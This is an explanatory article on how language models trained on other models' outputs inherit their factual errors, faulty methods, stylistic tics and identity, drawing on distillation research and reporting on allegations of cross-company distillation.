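# How language models inherit errors, style and claimed identity from the models that wrote their training data

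## How one model's outputs become another model's training data

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible continuation. Developers train one on a very large body of writing, adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, until its predictions fit that writing. People used to write nearly all of this training data, but other language models now write some of it. A model trained on their output can pick up their wrong answers, verbal habits and refusals. It can even pick up another model's name and tell users that the wrong company built it.

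The teacher is the model that writes the training data, and the student is the model that trains on it. Distillation is training a student to imitate a teacher. In practice, this usually means fine-tuning the student on text the teacher wrote. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a fairly small set of examples. Synthetic data is a broader term for any training text that a model wrote.

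A language model's training begins with pre-training, by far the largest stage, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a huge corpus of web pages, books and code. The resulting base model continues text fluently but has no settled character, and it may follow a question with similar questions instead of an answer. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. The developer fine-tunes it on example answers, then usually applies reinforcement learning, which scores the model's own attempts and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Once the assistant is in service, its operator normally places hidden instructions, called a system prompt, before each conversation. These often state the model's name and how it should behave.

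### Four routes from teacher to student

Deliberate distillation is the most direct route. A developer collects prompts, sends them to the teacher through its API (the paid interface through which software queries a model), saves the answers and fine-tunes the student on the pairs. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary Language Models*, call this "model imitation". They distinguish copying the teacher's skill at a single task, such as summarising news, from copying its behaviour in general, which takes a far more varied set of prompts. A model can also write the prompts when real ones are scarce. The researchers had ChatGPT generate 6,000 factual question-and-answer examples from a small seed set.

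Public datasets let developers train on another model's outputs without paying for API access. Alpaca, which Stanford researchers released in March 2023, holds 52,000 instructions with answers, all generated by prompting an OpenAI model. ShareGPT was a website where people posted their conversations with ChatGPT. Gudibande and colleagues took about 90,000 dialogues from it and had roughly 50,000 left after removing duplicates and non-English conversations. They added some 27,000 ChatGPT answers from a research corpus and 10,000 exchanges from public Discord channels. They collected all of this without contacting OpenAI's servers, so OpenAI's logs don't show that anyone gathered ChatGPT's outputs to train another model. The shared dialogues also lack the system prompt, which users never saw, so the data includes the behaviour that prompt caused but not the prompt itself.

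AI-written text also reaches new models through ordinary web data, which is known as web contamination. People paste chatbot answers into forums, articles and code repositories, and crawlers collect them for pre-training corpora. The developer doesn't choose a teacher model. The student learns from a diluted mixture of whichever models were popular when the crawl ran, and its developer may not know the proportions. Any accusation of copying has to account for this, because a model can sound somewhat like ChatGPT even if its developer never set out to imitate it.

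Finally, developers reuse their own models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes it as routine for leading labs to distil their large models into smaller, cheaper ones for customers. A company can also have last year's model write or grade examples for this year's, so a bad habit may survive for several generations after the data that first caused it has gone. The influence of grading is easy to miss because the new model may never train on the grader's text, but reinforcement learning still pushes it towards whatever the grader scores highly.

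### What the training objective rewards

All these routes except grading train the student with the same loss. Given a prompt x, the teacher produces an answer y with probability q(y|x), and the student produces it with probability p(y|x). For each example, the loss is −log p(y|x), which is small when the student has a high probability of giving the teacher's answer, and training adjusts the student's parameters slightly to reduce it. Because models write token by token, this loss is a sum with one term for each token of the answer. Gudibande and colleagues computed the loss only on ChatGPT's tokens in each conversation and used the user's words as context.

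Now average the loss over the answers the teacher gives to x. Because −log p equals −log q + log(q/p), the average splits into two parts:

average of −log p(y|x) = H(q) + KL(q‖p)

H(q), the average of −log q(y|x), is the teacher's entropy. It measures how varied the teacher's answers are and does not depend on the student. KL(q‖p), the average of log(q/p), is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from teacher to student. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the student gives every answer exactly as often as the teacher does. So the loss is lowest when the student copies the teacher perfectly, whether or not the teacher's answers are true.

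Training on a teacher's outputs can make a more accurate student worse. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the teacher gives the wrong one nine times in ten. A student that copies those odds has an average loss of 0.33 (in natural logarithms), and one that guesses evenly has a loss of 0.69. A student that is right nine times in ten has the highest loss, 2.08, so training will push it towards the wrong answer.

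If the developer discards some answers before training, the formula still holds, but q then describes only the answers that remain. This is why cleaning a public dataset can change what the student inherits. The student also has to estimate q from samples, because it is normally trained on one answer per prompt, not the teacher's full probabilities, which commercial APIs generally hide.

### Why the copy stays partial

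The formula gives the theoretical endpoint of training, but real students stop well short of it. One reason is that a small network lacks the capacity to represent everything a large one computes, so some divergence remains however long training lasts.

The training data also limits the student, and its coverage matters more than its volume. Gudibande and colleagues fine-tuned models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on between 0.3 and 150 million tokens of imitation data. Training on 100,000 ChatGPT outputs from a broad range of prompts did not improve scores on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, but training only on ChatGPT's answers to questions of that type improved them drastically. The loss constrains the student only on prompts in the dataset. On other prompts, the student has to generalise, and it may not do so as the teacher would.

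The third limit is the base model's prior training. Fine-tuning is usually short, and in these experiments it made a single pass through the data. Meta had pre-trained the largest base model, LLaMA-13B, on about a trillion tokens, several thousand times as much text as the largest imitation set. The base model keeps its own knowledge and gaps wherever the teacher's answers aren't relevant. Consistent with this, adding imitation data barely changed scores on general benchmarks, while using larger base models raised them steadily.

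Student models copy a teacher's style more reliably than its facts, because every training example carries the teacher's tone and layout, while a given fact may appear once or never. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best imitation model's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better, even though its factual accuracy was far lower. These results may not generalize, because the students were small by present standards and trained on ordinary chat answers. Companies are now accused of collecting thousands of times as many exchanges and of targeting reasoning traces, the working that a model writes before its final answer.

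### Distillation between companies

Distillation is legal and common, but companies dispute whether it requires permission. OpenAI's terms restrict the use of its outputs to develop competing models, and Anthropic's terms for Claude are similar. Some distillation is publicly documented. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, draws on a review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In one paper from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described taking about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translating them with a second OpenAI model and building 10,750 bilingual examples to train Qwen2.5-72B, a model by the Chinese company Alibaba. Alibaba researchers wrote in April 2025 that they had used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material for smaller Qwen models. These disclosures are the strongest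 evidence available because they come from the people who did the training, but the amounts of data are modest.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It added Alibaba in a letter of June 10, alleging more than 28.8 million exchanges between April 22 and June 5, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*. By September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) put the count for Alibaba at over 151 million. The two Alibaba figures cover overlapping weeks, so they cannot be added together.

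| Company and its models | Exchanges with Claude, February report (Anthropic) | Exchanges with Claude, September report (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba (Qwen) | not accused | over 151 million, May to July 2026 |
| Moonshot (Kimi) | over 3.4 million | over 23 million, May to July 2026 |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million, 14 days in July 2026 |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | no count |
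| Zhipu, also known as Z.ai (GLM) | not accused | over 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July 2026 |
| Xiaomi (MiMo) | not accused | over 400,000, 20 days in March and April 2026 |

Not every exchange with Claude necessarily became a training example. Anthropic says that Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up text it had already collected, and that Alibaba also used Claude for ordinary engineering work. It alleges that Moonshot passed its customers' requests to Claude, showed them Claude's answers as Kimi's, and kept at least some for training. Anthropic has an interest in these claims because it sells Claude and supports US controls on chip exports, and it argued in its February post that the campaigns strengthen the case for those controls. Its attributions rest largely on network addresses, request metadata and similar records that outsiders cannot inspect.

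The US government has sided with Anthropic and made broader allegations. The advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies allege that these companies have extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, and that distillation is the core of their development strategy. Parts of the advisory are hard to reconcile with model release dates. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the teachers that DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025 for its R1 and V3 models. Those two teachers came out in August and September 2025, long after the first releases of R1 and V3, so at most they could have contributed to later revisions. *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry,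 2026) reports that on September 30 OpenAI also accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation.

The accused companies DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to a request for comment on the advisory, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026), and the Chinese foreign ministry called the accusations unfounded. The commerce ministry gave a more substantive reply, reported in Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). It said that distillation is a normal technique worldwide and that some American firms have disclosed distilling Chinese models. *America’s Open-Model Paradox*, by the American investor Sequoia Capital, supports the latter claim, reporting that Western labs use Chinese models as teachers and as sources of synthetic data. However, Chinese developers often publish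 their models for anyone to download, so the American firms did not need fraudulent accounts to access them.

In July, US officials claimed that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to make its Kimi K3. Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, responded publicly that Fable 5 became public on July 1 and K3 launched on July 15, according to *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026). Other critics in the same article objected that officials had shown no evidence and that nobody holds copyright in a model's output. Xian's dates rule out Moonshot having built K3 from scratch on Fable 5's answers, but not a late round of fine-tuning, which can take days. Anthropic says that another lab, MiniMax, redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. The dates are also irrelevant to the older Claude models that the agencies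 list.

It is harder to settle how much distillation contributed to these models. In a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, a US official said Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Counts of exchanges cannot resolve this disagreement, because they measure what a company collected and not how much the student model gained from it. Anthropic says that in its own research, fewer exchanges than these were enough to produce a significant gain in coding, reasoning and the use of software tools. That finding is relevant, but it concerns Anthropic's student models and not Qwen or Kimi. Measuring distillation's contribution directly would require training the same base model with and without the teacher's text, and for Qwen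 or Kimi only the accused companies know exactly which text to leave out.

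## How a teacher's factual errors reach the student

A student can learn to give wrong answers in three ways. It can memorise a false statement from the teacher's text, such as a wrong date. It can copy a faulty method, such as ending lists one item early, and then make mistakes on inputs that appear nowhere in the training data. It can also learn to answer confidently on subjects where it lacks the teacher's knowledge, and so make up answers even if everything the teacher wrote was true. Fact-checking the teacher's text removes false statements and some faulty methods, but it doesn't stop the student from making up answers.

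### False statements and how consistently the teacher makes them

Fine-tuning can put falsehoods into a model. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, invented up to a million places, assigned each to a real country and trained a small Qwen model on them. The model learned them all. But this kind of learning is slow. In Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Google's PaLM 2-S took much longer to learn new facts than to learn to state facts it already knew. Most false statements are also new to the student, so it probably learns little from one that appears once in a dataset if it trains on that dataset for only a single pass.

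The student's accuracy also depends on whether the teacher makes the same mistake every time. Suppose two teachers each score 60% on questions with two possible answers. Teacher A has a 60% chance of being right on every question, and its errors are random. Teacher B is always right on 60% of the questions and always wrong on the other 40%. If the developer collects several answers to each question and the student learns to give the more common one, the student can score above 60% with Teacher A, because correct answers often outnumber the random errors, but with Teacher B it learns the wrong answer to 40% of the questions.

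| Answers collected per question | Accuracy of teacher A's student | Accuracy of teacher B's student |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 5 | 68% | 60% |
| 25 | 85% | 60% |
| 101 | 98% | 60% |

Teacher A's student becomes more accurate than its teacher because the teacher's errors are random and correct answers outnumber them in the training data. No amount of extra data helps teacher B's student. Teacher A's student benefits only if it outputs its most probable answer. If it learns the teacher's probabilities and samples from them, it is right 60% of the time, like the teacher.

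Many real datasets hold only one answer per question, so errors can average out only across questions that share a rule. A student that sees thousands of multiplications with scattered errors can still learn to multiply, because the correct rule fits the data better than any other. Errors in isolated facts don't average out this way. A student can't work out one composer's birthplace from the birthplaces of others, so a random error in the only answer does as much damage as a systematic one. Collecting more answers per question helps. In *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* (2026), students trained on several answers per question matched the teacher's average behaviour more closely and differed less from one another. Using several teachers helps only where they make different errors, and models from different developers often give the same wrong answers.

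A particle-physics experiment gives unusually clean evidence that students copy their teachers' specific mistakes. *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026) compares distilled classifiers of particle jets with otherwise identical classifiers trained without a teacher. In all 30 pairs, the distilled student repeated more of the teacher's mistakes than its counterpart did. It also made far fewer mistakes on the background jets that the teacher had correctly rejected, so distillation passed on the teacher's strengths as well as its errors.

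A student can move away from the truth while it moves closer to its teacher. Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025) call this "teacher hacking" in *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation*. To measure it, they defined the truth as the distribution of answers from a 3-billion-parameter model, the oracle. They trained an 800-million-parameter teacher on a sample of the oracle's answers, then used it to train a 250-million-parameter student to summarise news. Over 50 passes through a fixed dataset, the student kept getting closer to the teacher on unseen prompts, but its distance from the oracle fell and then rose again. In ordinary overfitting, the student would also have become worse at imitating the teacher on those prompts.

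The effect disappeared when the teacher wrote fresh answers for every pass, or when training stopped after one to three passes. Spreading a fixed number of answers over more prompts also reduced it, as did collecting two or three answers per prompt when the set of prompts was fixed. Short fine-tuning runs on varied prompts should therefore mostly avoid teacher hacking. The experiment used small, old models and gave the student the teacher's full token probabilities, so the thresholds may differ for a large student trained on text from an API.

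### Faulty methods

Students copy a flawed procedure at close to the teacher's rate. In *ErrOPD*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained teachers to score a list of eight items but to stop after the seventh in about a fifth of their outputs. The students, from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families, almost never made this error before training. Fine-tuning on the teachers' text raised their error rates by 19 to 23 percentage points, compared with teacher rates of 19 to 22%. The Qwen3 student's error didn't appear when the researchers took its most probable output each time, as many benchmarks do. Like teacher A's mistakes, the error occurred in a minority of outputs, so this method didn't select it, but users who receive sampled answers would still see it.

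The same experiment shows that the training method can slow this down. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answers and the teacher grades every token. One version minimises KL(q‖p), the same divergence as ordinary fine-tuning, where q is the teacher's probability and p the student's. The other minimises the reverse, KL(p‖q), which averages over what the student itself tends to write. At a point where the model either makes the error or avoids it, one training update shifts the student's log-odds of making it in proportion to:

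forward: q − p

reverse: p(1 − p)(logit q − logit p)

Here logit p means log(p/(1 − p)). With q = 0.2 and p = 0.0007, the forward push is nearly 50 times larger than the reverse push. Over 42 training steps, the forward version raised the students' error rates by 13 to 23 points on average, and the reverse version raised them by less than 0.05 points. The reverse version gives almost no training signal for an error the student almost never makes, but this only delays the error. In three of eight Qwen3 runs, the student acquired it within 210 steps, and Qwen3 students that already made it in 0.11% of samples acquired it within 42 steps.

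Training on wrong solutions to maths problems does little harm by comparison. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 4,618 reasoning traces from QwQ-32B-Preview, an Alibaba reasoning model. They repeated the training with traces that reached a wrong answer, and with correct traces they had damaged in various ways.

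| Training data | Average accuracy on four maths benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None (the student before fine-tuning) | 56.7% |
| Correct traces | 66.3% |
| Traces that reach a wrong answer | 63.1% |
| Correct traces, 70% of digits randomised | 62.0% |
| Correct traces, all digits randomised | 2.7% |
| Correct traces, all steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| Correct traces, all steps deleted but the final solution kept | 49.5% |

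The student trained on wrong solutions still got two-thirds of the benefit. Most of its shortfall comes from three problems on AIME, a competition paper with only 30 problems, so the true shortfall could be smaller or larger. The researchers conclude that the student mainly learns the structure of the reasoning: how to check a result, abandon a dead end and try something else. Unlike shuffling or deleting steps, a wrong final answer doesn't destroy that structure.

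The result is consistent with the averaging argument. Random digits contain no false rule to learn, and wrong solutions to different problems probably contain different mistakes. The experiment doesn't test a teacher that makes the same algebraic mistake in every trace, which would be more like the teachers that cut their lists short.

A weaker student model can start making errors when it copies its teacher's habit of rechecking answers without the skill to do it well. *Distillation Traps and Guards* (2026) examines prompts that students had solved before distillation but failed afterwards. On reasoning tasks, students often reached a correct intermediate answer, began an unnecessary check and switched to a wrong answer. When the teacher continued from the same point, it kept the correct answer 89 to 95% of the time.

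### Confident answers without the knowledge behind them

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued in a 2023 talk that even a dataset with no mistakes can teach a model to hallucinate, or state falsehoods as fact. As The Decoder reported, Schulman treats a pre-trained model as a store of facts and fine-tuning as training in how to use it. If a training example gives "sci-fi" as the genre of *Star Wars*, a model that has stored this fact learns to report it. But if an example gives "Solo" as the title of the Han Solo spin-off, a model with no record of the film learns to produce a title anyway. People who write training answers usually don't know which facts the model has stored, and the same problem arises when another model writes the answers. Schulman therefore predicted that small models trained on a larger model's answers, as Alpaca was, would hallucinate more.

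Gekhman and colleagues tested the underlying claim with short factual questions. They put each question to the base model many times and classed a fact as unknown if the model never gave the right answer. Then they fine-tuned copies of the model on datasets of equal size but with different shares of unknown facts. Every training answer was true. The copy trained only on unknown facts scored 37.5% on new questions when the researchers stopped training at its best point, and 25.8% after 50 passes. On facts that the base model had reliably got right, its accuracy fell from 95.6% to 55.8%. A simple formula fitted the runs well:

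test accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K is the fraction of the whole dataset made up of known examples that the model has learned so far, and U is the same for unknown examples. Learning an unknown fact lowers accuracy slightly more than learning a known one raises it. The harm appears late in training because the model takes so long to learn the unknown facts. Training that stopped at the best point, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, did almost no harm.

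The researchers also tried replacing the answers to unknown facts with "I don't know". In a dataset where half the facts were unknown, this raised accuracy on the questions the model chose to answer from 43.0% to 61.8%, and extended training no longer reduced it. But the model answered only 59% of the questions. If the rest are counted as missed, it got about 36% of all questions right, fewer than before, so the change made the model more honest about what it didn't know without adding to its knowledge.

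Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, showed that a model's guesses on unfamiliar questions can follow the distribution of answers to unfamiliar questions in its training data. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions with answers A to D. For questions on unfamiliar material, they made half the training answers B and half C. The less familiar a test question was, the closer the model's predictions came to an even split between B and C. A second model, whose unfamiliar examples had answers spread evenly over the four letters, moved towards an even split over all four.

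A model trained on open questions, with "I don't know" as the answer to the unfamiliar ones, gave that reply more often as test questions became less familiar. When the same number of "I don't know" answers were assigned at random, the model gave the reply about equally often whether or not it knew the subject. So how a student answers unfamiliar questions depends on what the teacher wrote about subjects unfamiliar to the student. A well-informed teacher normally writes fluent, specific answers on those subjects, and the student learns to do the same.

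Later work confirms the effect but disputes its cause. *From Parameters to Prompts* (2025) repeats the comparison on Llama 3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The gap between training on known and unknown facts widened with more training and was smaller in models that were already instruction-tuned. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) cites controlled studies that extend the finding to long answers and to individual claims in instruction data.

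Kaplan and colleagues reproduced a loss of about 15 points, then tested whether the model had learned to bluff or had overwritten its knowledge. They used facts about invented places, some with realistic names, such as Bergadena (from Bergamo and Pasadena), and others with random codes as names. If unknown facts simply taught bluffing, both kinds of name should have done equal harm. But with a million facts, the realistic names cut accuracy on real places by 39 points, and the codes by at most 4. According to the researchers, the model represents similar names in similar ways, so storing "Bergadena is in Greece" also pushes its answer for Milan towards Greece.

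This result counts against bluffing as the explanation for lost knowledge. But it doesn't refute Schulman's original point, because the test covers only questions that the model could answer before fine-tuning. Schulman's prediction also covers questions that the model could never answer, and Kang's experiments support the prediction for those. Both effects can occur in the same student.

The same researchers tested a real teacher's text by fine-tuning a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 15,000 Alpaca examples. The model's instruction-following score rose from 38.8% to 50.5%, but its accuracy on held-out facts ended 7.4 points below its peak and 2.6 points below where it started. This loss from ordinary distillation data was much smaller than the loss in the experiments designed to cause it.

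### From ChatGPT's imitators to distilled reasoning models

The 2023 imitation experiments by Gudibande and colleagues show how easily people miss this kind of error. About 70 crowd workers compared answers from the imitation models and ChatGPT on 255 prompts, without knowing which model had written which. They rated the best imitator highly, and GPT-4 as a judge showed the same trends. But broad imitation of ChatGPT cut accuracy on Natural Questions from 20% to 15% for LLaMA-13B and from 17% to 10% for LLaMA-7B. The share of answers that GPT-4 classed as authoritative in tone rose from 57% to 98%. The imitator gave a tidy but completely wrong numbered list when asked how one machine-learning algorithm improves on another.

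Targeted imitation raised the 13B model to 27%, close to ChatGPT's 31%. The drop after broad imitation is harder to interpret. The researchers attribute it to a mismatch between conversational training data and the benchmarks. Learned guessing may also have contributed, although they trained for only one pass, whereas the harm from unknown facts in Gekhman's study developed over many. The experiment can't separate the effect of guessing from that of the change in format.

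Work on reasoning models has overturned part of the 2023 result. Gudibande's student models gained nothing in maths or programming from broad imitation. Li and colleagues later fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on only 17,000 reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1, and its score on the 2024 AIME paper rose from 16.7% to 56.7%, above the 44.6% of OpenAI's o1-preview. The base model was far stronger than LLaMA-13B, and the data concentrated on hard problems with solutions that the developers had checked. LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed, produced much the same gains. This suggests that the student model learned to make better use of knowledge it already had.

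Factual recall has not improved in the same way. In *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025), four students trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces (three Qwen models and one Llama) hallucinated much more than the ordinary assistant versions of those models on three benchmarks. R1 itself hallucinated more than its non-reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-V3, on all six tests of long factual answers in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025). *Distillation Traps and Guards* offers an explanation: reinforcement learning rewards the teacher for answering even when it is unsure, and distillation passes that overconfidence on. The results fit this explanation, but the R1 students differ from the assistant versions in their whole post-training. Unlike the physicists' work with classifiers, these comparisons did not count how often a student repeated its teacher's own errors.

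The student's size also affects whether distillation increases factual errors. *Improving Argument Saliency Coverage in Small LLMs for Long Legal Opinion Summarization* (2026) compares students of different sizes taught by Qwen3-14B and GPT-5-mini. Students of every size left out fewer important points after distillation, but the 0.6-billion-parameter student made more factual errors with either teacher. Errors fell in students with at least 1.7 billion parameters when Qwen3-14B was the teacher, but only in those with at least 4 billion when the teacher was GPT-5-mini. The smallest students had learned to include as much as the teacher did before they could state it accurately. Missing background knowledge can't fully explain their errors, because the legal opinion was in the prompt.

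More text from the teacher may not fill the remaining gaps in a student's knowledge. *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall* (2026) sorts factual questions by how certain a potential teacher, OLMo-2 7B Instruct, was of the answer. After ordinary pre-training alone, a student correctly answered 67% of the questions in the fifth where the teacher was most certain and 5% in the fifth where it was least certain. The questions the student still missed were mostly ones on which the teacher was also uncertain.

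## How a student picks up its teacher's style and verbal habits

Gudibande's imitation models picked up ChatGPT's style far better than its knowledge. Researchers study how style passes from teacher to student by measuring features that a program can count: favourite words, answer openings, sentence templates such as "It's not X, it's Y", punctuation, headings, bullet points and answer length. Reasoning models also have habits in their traces, such as writing "Wait" before rechecking a step.

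### Measuring over-use

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verbal Tics in Frontier Language Models*, define a verbal tic as a recurring expression that has little to do with what the conversation needs at that point. A frequent phrase isn't necessarily a tic, since a legal assistant often has to write "the defendant". The paper recommends comparing a model's text with human writing that serves a similar purpose.

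The usual measure is a ratio. Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025), in *Antislop*, had each model write 2,000 pieces from creative-writing prompts, then calculated for every word and short phrase:

over-use ratio = frequency in the model's text / frequency in human text

If a phrase appears 120 times in a million words of the model's stories and 5 times in a human corpus of 50 million words, its rates are 120 and 0.1 per million words, and the ratio is 1,200. Five more instances in the human corpus would halve that ratio. Very large ratios are therefore unstable, and they often depend as much on how rarely people write a phrase as on how often the model does. Google's Gemma-3-12B used the name "Elara" 85,513 times as often as people do. The template "It's not X, it's Y" was only 6.3 times as common in some models as in human writing, but a small ratio can add more instances to a page than a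 very large one if people already use the phrase often.

The ratio also depends on which human writing the researchers choose for comparison. Dolan's *One of AI's most annoying writing habits has a 2,000-year-old history* (2026) reports that models over-use the "not X, but Y" figure in some genres and under-use it in others. *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (2026) reports that frontier models over-use inanimate subjects and nouns turned into verbs, but less so in essays.

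Lists of tells go out of date quickly. *SlopBench* (2026) scores sixteen classes of tell and finds that the typical model uses six of them, including three of the best known, no more than people do. In *AI Tells*, a study by the marketing agency Graphite, Druck (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses em dashes 88% less often than people did before ChatGPT. But Astra uses negative descriptions, which say what something is not, 12 times as often as human writers do, and Claude makes "less X, more Y" comparisons 82 times as often. Franzen (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 uses em-dashes 99% less often and sounds more human*, reported that Graphite also counted 2,548 words and patterns that Claude Opus 5.5 uses at least twice as often as people writing on the same topics. A check for the famous tells of 2023 could therefore miss most of the habits that a current teacher passes on to its student.

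### Recognising a model by its prose

Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, measured how distinctive each model's overall style is by training a classifier to identify which model wrote an answer. They collected 11,000 answers each from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, using the same prompts for all five. They fine-tuned a text-embedding model, which converts a passage into a list of numbers, on 10,000 answers per model and tested it on the rest. It identified the right model 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

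The researchers then altered the answers in various ways and trained a new classifier on each version.

| Version of the answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original | 97.1% |
| Words only, without punctuation or formatting | 95.1% |
| Words only, in random order | 88.9% |
| Formatting only, with the words masked | 73.1% |
| Paraphrased by another model | 91.4% |
| Translated into Chinese | 91.8% |
| Summarised in one paragraph | 58.1% |

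Word choice alone was enough to identify the source of most answers, and the first token was enough for about half. ChatGPT often began with "Certainly", while Claude tended to refer back to the prompt with phrases like "according to the text". The classifier lost little accuracy when a second model paraphrased or translated the answers, so it probably relied on what the original model mentioned, in what order and in how much detail. Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) also found in *Every Model Leaves a Trace* that attribution gets harder as the wording changes but remains possible. Their method could also recognise distilled models and different LoRA adaptations of one base model.

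Sun's team also ran two experiments on inheritance. In the first, they fine-tuned base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B on the same ChatGPT dialogues. A classifier's accuracy at telling the two models apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, where guessing would give 50%. In the second, they fine-tuned one copy of the base model Qwen2.5-7B on answers from Llama's assistant version and another copy on answers from Gemma's. A classifier told the two students apart 98.9% of the time, almost as reliably as it did the teachers (99.9%). The second experiment is better evidence of inheritance because the students differed only in their teacher. In the first, any shared dataset, even one written by people, might have made the models more alike.

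The same classifier can show which other model a given model most resembles. The researchers left one model's answers out of the classifier's training data, then had it assign those answers to one of five other models. It attributed 82.8% of Grok's answers to ChatGPT. This doesn't prove that Grok trained on ChatGPT's text, because the classifier had to pick one of the five. Resemblance also doesn't show which model learned from the other. The classifier attributed 55.9% of ChatGPT's answers to Phi-4, a Microsoft model that came out months after GPT-4o and had trained on a large amount of synthetic data.

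### Which properties change, and by how much

In *LLM See, LLM Do*, Shimabucoro, Ruder and colleagues (2024) measured properties of students' text before and after distillation. Llama 2 7B and Mixtral-8x7B each answered the 52,000 Alpaca prompts. The researchers then fine-tuned three students (those two models and Llama 2 13B) on each set of answers. Length changed most, more than doubling in some students. Lexical diversity, which is higher when a text repeats fewer words, changed by up to 16%, and readability scores by around 8%. Models that trained on their own answers changed less and wrote slightly shorter text.

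Students' answers didn't always move closer to their teacher's in length. Before training, Llama 2 7B averaged 196 tokens per answer and Mixtral averaged 148. When each trained on the other's answers, both wrote longer answers, by over 100% in some instances. Llama moved further from Mixtral's original average, and Mixtral overshot Llama's. A teacher's average length on one set of prompts therefore doesn't reliably predict how its student will write on another.

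The researchers also tried to steer students by selecting their training data, a method they call active inheritance. For each prompt they collected several answers and kept the one that scored best on a chosen property, for example the longest or least toxic answer. A control student trained on randomly chosen answers. The table gives results for the version in which Llama 2 7B wrote ten candidate answers per prompt.

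| Property | Student | Before training | Random answers | Selected answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length (tokens) | Llama 2 7B | 196 | 184 | 211 |
| Length (tokens) | Mixtral-8x7B | 148 | 290 | 313 |
| Lexical diversity score | Llama 2 7B | 56.4 | 63.1 | 72.9 |
| Lexical diversity score | Mixtral-8x7B | 55.5 | 67.7 | 79.4 |
| Worst-case toxicity score | Llama 2 7B | 71.7 | 68.1 | 50.7 |
| Worst-case toxicity score | Mixtral-8x7B | 65.2 | 70.3 | 43.2 |

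Selection moved every property in the intended direction, but not all of the change came from selection. Mixtral's answers grew by 142 tokens with random data, the control, and by only 23 more with selection, so most of that increase was ordinary inheritance. Selection cut toxicity sharply in both models, while random data barely changed it in Llama and raised it in Mixtral. Steering length was less reliable when five different models supplied the candidate answers. Llama then averaged 326 tokens after training on the longest answers, fewer than the 344 it averaged after training on random ones.

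Distillation also changed which answers the students preferred when they were used as judges. Their agreement with other models' choices rose by up to 13.2%, although the base model still influenced their preferences more than the teacher did. If a developer used such a student as a grader, it could pass on its teacher's preferences.

### Why a small dataset is enough

Almost every training answer involves the same stylistic choices, such as how to begin. If 600 of 1,000 training answers open with "Certainly!", all 1,000 examples adjust roughly the same probability. That is enough data to estimate a 60% rate to within about 1.5 percentage points (one standard error).

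The student can usually produce the teacher's style before fine-tuning. A base model's training data includes formal and chatty prose, with and without bullet points, so fine-tuning only has to make one style more likely. In *The Last Fingerprint*, Freeburg (2026) found that models had a latent tendency to use em dashes before reinforcement learning from human feedback, and that how strongly it showed afterwards varied by developer. When Freeburg told twelve models to avoid formatting, most still used em dashes, but Meta's Llama models used none.

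Ordinary fine-tuning also gives style the same weight as substance, because its loss counts every token equally. *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?* (2026) divides a teacher's text into capability tokens, which help solve the problem, and style tokens, which affect only the phrasing. If the teacher and student come from different developers, their styles differ more, and part of the student's training goes into learning the teacher's style. The paper proposes having the teacher write the capability tokens and the student write the style tokens.

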